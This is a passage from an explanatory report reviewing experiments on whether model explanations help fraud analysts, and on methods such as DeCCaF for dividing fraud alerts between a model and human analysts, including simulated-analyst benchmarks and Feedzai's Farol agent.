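| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 1.6% |

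The score cut the average time by 28 seconds, a highly significant change. About 22 of those seconds were saved because analysts escalated fewer cases. The score also raised accuracy significantly, but not enough to change the money lost, because analysts refused fewer honest customers but caught about the same share of fraud, and missed fraud costs far more than a refused customer.

Adding a real explanation slowed the analysts again, significantly for TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. It did not significantly change the money lost, and the placebos did about as well. Amarasinghe and colleagues tried many other values for the costs and still found no significant difference between conditions. Since the explanations came last, practice should have made those reviews faster, so the true slowdown may be larger. But some analysts said they had checked the explanations against the data, which they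 might not have time to do at work.

The experiment can't rule out a moderate effect on fraud detection. Recall was 49% with the score alone and 38% to 41% with real explanations, but the difference was not significant with only about 75 frauds in each condition.

The analysts were certain of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with a real explanation, but they did not escalate significantly fewer cases. They rated the quality of the placebos low, so they could tell good explanations from bad ones, but this made no visible difference to their results. In interviews, one analyst described ignoring explanations that made no sense. The analysts also wanted to know how accurate similar explanations had been in the past and whether they matched the team's usual reasoning.

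### Why the two experiments disagree

In 2021 the analysts were most accurate with data alone, while in the follow-up they were more accurate with the score, with or without explanations. One reason is the share of fraud, because analysts who are used to 15% fraud will approve most cases and do badly when half are fraudulent. If they had made errors at the same rates in a sample with 15% fraud, data alone would no longer have come first in 2021. Their accuracy would have been about 77% with data alone, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations.

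This doesn't explain why the score lowered accuracy in one experiment and raised it in the other. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the unusual amount of fraud may have upset the analysts' judgement, but small samples and chance are also plausible explanations. The follow-up is the better guide because its cases and choices were closer to real work. Even there, accuracy is a poor measure, since an analyst who approved everything would have scored 85%, higher than the analysts scored in any condition.

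Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, tested whether the explanations contained useful information that the analysts might have missed. They trained machine-learning models on the case data, the fraud score and an explanation, and compared them with one trained without explanations. The models with explanations lost 7.1% to 10.3% of the possible money and the one without lost 9.7%, but the differences were not significant. Each model learned from only 1,000 cases, so a small benefit could have gone undetected. Still, the result makes sense, because an explanation is calculated from the same data and model as the score, so it can draw an analyst's attention to something but adds no new evidence about the customer.

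### Eight versions of Shapley values

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, asked whether a better version of Shapley values would help. They compared eight versions that differ in how they fill in an unknown input. To make the comparison fair, they trained networks of the same design to calculate all eight and showed the results in the same kind of chart.

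The 37 participants, only five of whom were professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews across five datasets covering card fraud, maternal health, income and two kinds of credit. The researchers assigned explanations at random and included cases without one, which avoids the problem of fixed stages in the earlier experiments. Participants chose "risk" or "no risk", then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

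The table gives odds ratios with standard errors. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each explanation with no explanation, and a ratio above 1 means better odds of a correct decision or of a higher confidence rating. The ratios for clarity compare each explanation with the average explanation.

| Unknown inputs replaced by | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 ± 0.20 | 1.20 ± 0.15 | 0.57 ± 0.06 |
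| The average | 1.05 ± 0.21 | 1.49 ± 0.19 | 1.17 ± 0.14 |
| Random values within a range | 0.84 ± 0.16 | 1.02 ± 0.13 | 0.79 ± 0.09 |
| Values from a random real case | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.14 | 1.18 ± 0.14 |
| Values each drawn from a separate case | 1.19 ± 0.23 | 1.20 ± 0.16 | 1.52 ± 0.19 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.99 ± 0.19 | 1.58 ± 0.20 | 1.23 ± 0.14 |
| Values that would change the model's decision | 1.02 ± 0.20 | 1.55 ± 0.20 | 1.25 ± 0.16 |
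| Values from cases with selected scores | 0.79 ± 0.15 | 1.30 ± 0.16 | 0.68 ± 0.08 |

No version significantly improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. For the version with the highest ratio, 1.19, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 75% of the time without an explanation, that interval means they could be right anywhere from 71% to 84% of the time with one. The effect on confidence is clearer, especially for the three versions with ratios around 1.5.

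Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also checked whether the technical scores used to rank explanations predict what people think of those explanations. These scores include faithfulness, which measures whether the model becomes less certain when the inputs an explanation marks as important are removed, and sparsity, which is higher when an explanation concentrates on fewer inputs. None of the scores was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. The version in the last row of the table was the sparsest, yet participants tended to find it confusing. The researchers did not test whether the scores predict accuracy, but the explanations had no clear effect on accuracy, so there was little to predict.

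### Is this automation bias?

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of a "severe risk of automation bias" because confidence rose but accuracy did not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. This definition concerns what people do with the output, so confidence is only indirect evidence of automation bias. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, similarly distinguishes trust from behaviour.

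A direct test looks at cases where the machine is wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as changing a correct decision after seeing wrong advice. The 2026 experiment did not record participants' decisions before they saw the score, and the paper does not report whether explanations made people follow wrong scores more often. Participants were much less accurate when the score was further from the truth (odds ratio 0.19 ± 0.02). Bad scores may have misled them, or those cases may have been hard for people and models alike.

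The confidence could also have a more innocent explanation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites earlier research in which people became more confident when they had ample information from several sources. But the unchanged average accuracy does not rule out automation bias, because explanations might make people follow the score more often both when it is right and when it is wrong, and the two effects could cancel out.

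The warning is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers released the 3,735 reviews, including the model's predictions and the participants' decisions, so others could compare how often people agreed with wrong scores when they saw an explanation and when they didn't.

### What Bizarro's keynote says about the evidence

In the November 2025 keynote, Bizarro presented the 2021 experiment as a "Key Finding": analysts were faster but less accurate with explanations than with data alone. The drop in accuracy in 2021 was not statistically significant, and in the follow-up, accuracy was higher with explanations (81% to 83%) than with data alone (77%). The speed came from the score, since adding explanations in the follow-up made analysts slower. Bizarro's slides omit the follow-up, which he co-authored. In them he also draws the broader lesson that companies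 should judge product features by real-world performance, which the later experiments support well.

### Explanations for developers, auditors and customers

Explanations can still help developers and auditors. An analyst wants to know whether a payment is fraudulent, but a developer or auditor wants to know what the model relies on, and feature attribution addresses that question directly. When Bento and colleagues applied TimeSHAP to the account-takeover model, two inputs contributed nothing to any score. Both had the same value in every sequence, a fault that a developer could then fix. The customer's age contributed a lot, and a later audit found a higher false positive rate for older customers. The explanation gave the researchers a reason to examine age, but they needed the audit to show that the model was treating people unequally. A low contribution from age would not have shown that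 the model was fair either, because other inputs can act as proxies for age.

Regulators and customers may also want reasons for a decision. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) reports what experts thought of several kinds of explanation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Some found charts of Shapley values confusing or possibly misleading, but the experts considered them partly suitable for helping customers contest a decision, because a customer who sees which inputs counted knows what to ask about. The charts can only help in this way if they reflect what the model did, and the disagreement between LIME and TreeInterpreter shows that a bank could give the same customer quite different reasons depending on the method it chose.

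## Dividing cases between a model and a team of analysts

If explanations don't reliably improve analysts' decisions, a bank can still try to improve how it assigns cases to analysts. The review band is a simple way to do this. The model decides the cases it can classify with high confidence and passes the rest to analysts. Since 2022 Feedzai's researchers have worked on methods that also consider which cases each analyst tends to get wrong and how many cases each can handle.

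### Learning to defer

Sending analysts the cases the model is least certain about ignores whether analysts do any better on them. Suppose an analyst has time for one of two cases. On case 1, the model has a 55% chance of being right and the analyst has a 50% chance. On case 2, the model has an 80% chance and the analyst has a 95% chance. The model is less certain about case 1, but giving the analyst that case yields 0.50 + 0.80 = 1.30 correct decisions on average, while giving the analyst case 2 yields 0.55 + 0.95 = 1.50.

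Learning to defer means training a system to make the better choice. In the original version, which David Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, two neural networks learn together. One classifies cases, and the other decides whether to hand each case to a person. The system's loss on a training case is

(1 − *s*) × model's loss + *s* × (person's error + γ),

where *s* is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't, the person's error is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and γ is a fixed charge for deferring. Later researchers extended the idea to teams.

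*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) argues that these methods require data that banks rarely have. The system must be trained on how every person on the team would have decided every case. But fraud analysts see only a small share of payments, perhaps 5%, and they don't normally review the same cases as each other. If all *n* members of a team reviewed every case, the team would get through only 1/*n* as many. Predicting the missing decisions is also risky, because analysts see the hardest cases, and their performance on those may not show how they would do on easier ones.

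The methods also don't account for how many cases each analyst can review. They choose the best decision-maker for each case separately, so an analyst who was better than the model and every colleague on every case would get the whole day's work. Training the two networks together doesn't reward the classifier for accuracy on cases it will hand over. If the analysts are away, the bank must rely on the model for the cases it handles worst.

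Leitão and colleagues ran no experiments, but they suggested training the fraud model first and the assignment system afterwards. They also pointed out that a bank rarely learns whether a refused payment was fraud, so it often can't tell whether the analyst who refused it was right. Training the two in this order would not solve that problem.

### Assigning a whole batch at once

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) built a method called DeCCaF on that suggestion in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. It needs a decision from only one analyst for each past case. An ordinary fraud model first flags suspicious applications, and DeCCaF then divides these alerts between a second model and the analysts.

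The second model estimates the probability that a flagged application is fraudulent. A third estimates the probability that a particular analyst would decide it correctly. This third model covers the whole team and takes the analyst's identity as an input, so it can learn habits that the analysts share as well as individual ones. This should help when the bank has few recorded decisions from each person.

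In training, the researchers weight each past case by how serious an error on it would be, which pushes the models to prioritize getting fraud cases right. A missed fraud counts as 1 and a wrongful refusal as λ. In the main test λ was 0.057, so one missed fraud counted as much as about 18 wrongful refusals. The researchers derived this value of λ from the common aim of catching the most fraud at a false positive rate of 5%.

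Finally, a solver program assigns all the alerts in a batch, such as a day's work. It looks for the assignment with the highest total probability of correct decisions, while giving each alert to one decision-maker and each analyst a set number of alerts. The bank supplies these numbers when it runs the solver, so it doesn't have to retrain anything when an analyst takes a day off.

An invented example shows why the whole batch matters. Analysts A and B can each take one case, and their expected costs are:

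| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 1 | 2 |
| Analyst B | 2 | 10 |

If the bank assigns the cases one at a time, it gives case 1 to A, who has the lower cost. Only B is then free for case 2, so the total is 1 + 10 = 11. If the bank considers both cases before assigning either, it gives case 1 to B and case 2 to A, for a total of 2 + 2 = 4. This total is lower because A's cost is 8 less than B's on case 2 but only 1 less on case 1.

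DeCCaF does not quite minimise expected cost in this way, because it uses the costs only as training weights. The solver adds up cost-weighted probabilities, which range from 0 to 1 for every case. These rank the decision-makers correctly within a case but can distort comparisons between cases. More is at stake in an application that is probably fraudulent than in one that is probably honest, yet both get the same weight in the total. Multiplying each case's probabilities by *p* + λ(1 − *p*), where *p* is the case's chance of fraud, would correct this.

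### Savings with nine simulated analysts

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on the base Bank Account Fraud dataset with teams of nine simulated analysts. The main competitor, One-vs-All, trains a separate model for each analyst and gives each case to the analyst most likely to be right, or to the next best if that analyst has no time left. The table shows the average cost per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud counted as 1.

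| Honest applicants flagged | Wrongful refusals equal to one missed fraud | Refuse all | Model only | Random assignment | One-vs-All | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 18 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 18 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
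| 15% | 3.5 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF was significantly better than One-vs-All in five of the six settings, and the result in the top row of the table was inconclusive. The abstract gives an average saving of 8.4% without naming the baseline. The baseline is probably One-vs-All, since the savings in the table average about 9% against that method and 13% against random assignment.

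The researchers credit the gain to modelling the team jointly. But One-vs-All also assigns cases one at a time, without the solver, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the joint model from that of the solver. Each setting had 25 test runs, all with the same nine analysts, and a different team could give different results. The researchers also had the model and each analyst take about a tenth of the alerts, so people decided roughly 90% of them. The test therefore mainly measures how well the work is divided among people, whereas a bank could let the model decide far more of the alerts.

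Alves and colleagues noted that the system might harm the most skilled analyst by sending them the hardest cases, which would lower their measured accuracy. They suggested giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide new data for retraining.

### How the group simulates analysts

Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, had earlier published a dataset with the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts. To produce a decision, their program starts from the true answer and flips it with a probability that depends on the application:

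chance of refusing an honest applicant = σ(β₀ − α*s*)

chance of approving a fraudster = σ(β₁ + α*s*)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. β₀ and β₁ set the analyst's basic error rates, *s* is a scaled, weighted sum of the application's details and the fraud model's score, and α controls how much *s* affects the analyst's decisions. When α*s* is 0, an analyst with β₀ = −1 and β₁ = −1.5 refuses 27% of honest applicants and approves 18% of fraudsters. If an application looks more suspicious to the analyst, so that α*s* is −1, these rates become 50% and 8%.

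Different weights produce different kinds of analyst. Standard analysts use the model's score and about twelve other details, and are on average as unfair to older applicants as the model. "Sparse" analysts use fewer details, "model-agreeing" analysts mostly follow the score, and "unfair" analysts are more likely to refuse honest older applicants.

In the 2023 benchmark, the model refused the 5% of applications with the highest scores, analysts reviewed the next highest until they ran out of time, and the system approved the rest. Alves and colleagues compared random assignment with two methods that used predictions of each analyst's errors. One method assigned cases one at a time, and the other assigned the whole batch together. The table covers the tests in which analysts could take half of each batch of 5,000 applications. Cost is the number of missed frauds plus about 0.05 for each wrongful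 refusal, and the ratio is between the false positive rates (FPR) of the two age groups.

| Team | Random: cost | Random: ratio | Case by case: cost | Case by case: ratio | Whole batch: cost | Whole batch: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 750 | 0.29 | 776 | 0.34 | 768 | 0.36 |
| Standard | 731 | 0.31 | 757 | 0.33 | 777 | 0.35 |
| Sparse | 764 | 0.29 | 758 | 0.32 | 737 | 0.34 |
| Model-agreeing | 814 | 0.39 | 905 | 0.40 | 784 | 0.36 |
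| Unfair | 712 | 0.20 | 712 | 0.22 | 682 | 0.24 |

The model alone had a cost of 918 and a ratio of 0.33. All three methods lowered that cost, but random assignment had the lowest cost for the mixed and standard teams. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to predict those analysts' errors well, while the errors of the other kinds of analysts were easier to predict. Assigning the whole batch together greatly reduced the cost with model-agreeing analysts but slightly increased it with standard ones, so the gain in the two-case example is not guaranteed when the estimates are poor.

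The amount of data may explain why DeCCaF did better a year later. It learned from about 2,900 decisions by each of nine analysts, and its costs rose when the researchers gave it fewer decisions. A bank with a large team or high staff turnover might therefore gain little from it.

The effect on fairness was small and mixed. Compared with random assignment, whole-batch assignment raised the ratio for every team except the model-agreeing one, but even a ratio of 0.36 is far from parity. The unfair team had the lowest costs and the lowest ratios, so a bank that chose its team by cost alone could end up with the most biased one. None of the methods was designed to improve fairness, and the 2024 study of DeCCaF left that to future work.

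In May 2025, Feedzai (2025) announced OpenL2D, an open-source program for creating simulated analysts. Users choose the average and spread of each weight, the target error rates or costs, and the workload limits. They can also add bias against a chosen group and apply the program to other data, such as the Adult income dataset. Feedzai's accompanying paper in *Scientific Data*, *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making*, describes a version of FiFAR with 30,000 alerts. Its main finding was that the ranking of methods changes significantly with the analysts available, so a method's success with one team is weak evidence of how it will perform with another.

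### Why simulate them at all?

The researchers' reason is the amount of labor required. To test any possible assignment, they need every analyst's decision on every test case. In 2023, Alves and colleagues found only two suitable public datasets of decisions by real people, one covering 4,374 chest X-rays and the other 1,471 tweets. If 50 analysts each reviewed 30,000 alerts, they would make 1.5 million reviews. In the group's 2022 experiment, real analysts who saw the model's score averaged 51 seconds per review. At that rate, 1.5 million reviews would take more than 21,000 hours.

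This is a good reason to begin with simulations, but it doesn't make the savings real. The OpenL2D researchers found that their analysts resemble real ones in consistency and in how often they agree with each other. DeCCaF, however, depends on predicting which cases each person gets wrong, and here a formula supplies the pattern. The simulated analysts also seem unusually good at catching fraud. In the main setting with 5% of honest applicants flagged, they caught 83% of it, while the real analysts in 2022 caught 49% with the model's score. (Those analysts were reviewing a retailer's payments, so the comparison is rough.)

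A simulation also provides the true answer for every applicant the analysts refused, and DeCCaF uses these answers in training. A real bank does not have them, a problem Leitão and colleagues described in 2022. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), which comes from outside the group, is more cautious. It uses randomised audits with known results to decide which ranges of scores a bank may automate, and leaves cases with analysts where there is too little evidence.

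A bank could test DeCCaF without having every analyst review every case. It could let DeCCaF assign a random sample of alerts, assign the rest as usual, and compare fraud losses and complaints from honest customers between the two groups. It would still need a way to check whether the transactions it refused were fraudulent.

### When fraud or the analysts change

Fraudsters adapt, so a model may make a confident prediction about a kind of application that was not in its training data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) tried to make the assignment system detect this. They estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant data, and use it to choose how to assign a case.

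Pearson's master's thesis, *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), describes two methods. One measures how close a case is to the training data and lowers the model's confidence when the case is far away. The other uses a similar measure to send familiar cases through learning to defer and unfamiliar ones directly to people. Both account for costs and capacity limits. Pearson and colleagues report that both methods beat the best existing ones on fraud data and gave more accurate probabilities.

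The thesis tested the methods by adding noise to the data, again with simulated analysts. Random noise differs from a criminal's deliberate change of tactics. Also, sending unfamiliar cases to people helps only if people handle them better than the model does. In these tests, the formula the researchers used to simulate the analysts determined whether they did.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), by outside researchers, describes a way to allocate cases among several experts without training a deferral model. It uses conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In fraud detection, a set containing both "fraud" and "legitimate" would send the case to a person. This could suit a bank whose team often changes, but the guarantee assumes that new cases resemble old ones, so it also weakens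 when fraud changes.

Analysts' performance also changes during the day. DeCCaF limits the number of cases per person but treats each person as equally careful from the first case to the last. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) adds each person's accumulated workload to the decision, so the system gives more cases to the model as the person tires. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) instead tracks how often the person has been right so far. It improved on standard learning to defer in image classification, chest X-ray diagnosis and hate-speech detection. But the fatigue study simulated tiredness on image datasets, and in the drift study the person's accuracy depended only on the time, not on the difficulty of the cases. The drift researchers call for data from real working sessions, which Feedzai's clients are well placed to collect.

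### Farol, an AI agent for fraud analysis

In September 2026 Feedzai introduced Farol, an AI agent that does part of the analysts' work. On its *Resources* page, the company presents Farol as a way to handle rising workloads in risk teams that are not growing as fast as financial crime.

A month earlier, Feedzai had written in *What Agentic AI Actually Changes in Fraud Prevention* (2026) that an institution must be able to prove what an agent did, why, on whose authority, and which human is accountable. It predicted that the first major regulatory action over such agents would target an institution that couldn't do so. This requirement keeps accountability with a person, but a manager can be accountable for thousands of cases that an agent closes and nobody reads. It does not determine which cases an analyst must still decide.

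None of the five recent papers on Feedzai's research page in November 2026 was about Farol, though the company may have released results elsewhere. The group could test the agent using the design of its earlier experiments on explanations. Analysts would review similar cases with and without the agent, and the researchers would compare the money lost, the time taken, and how often analysts corrected the agent when it was wrong.
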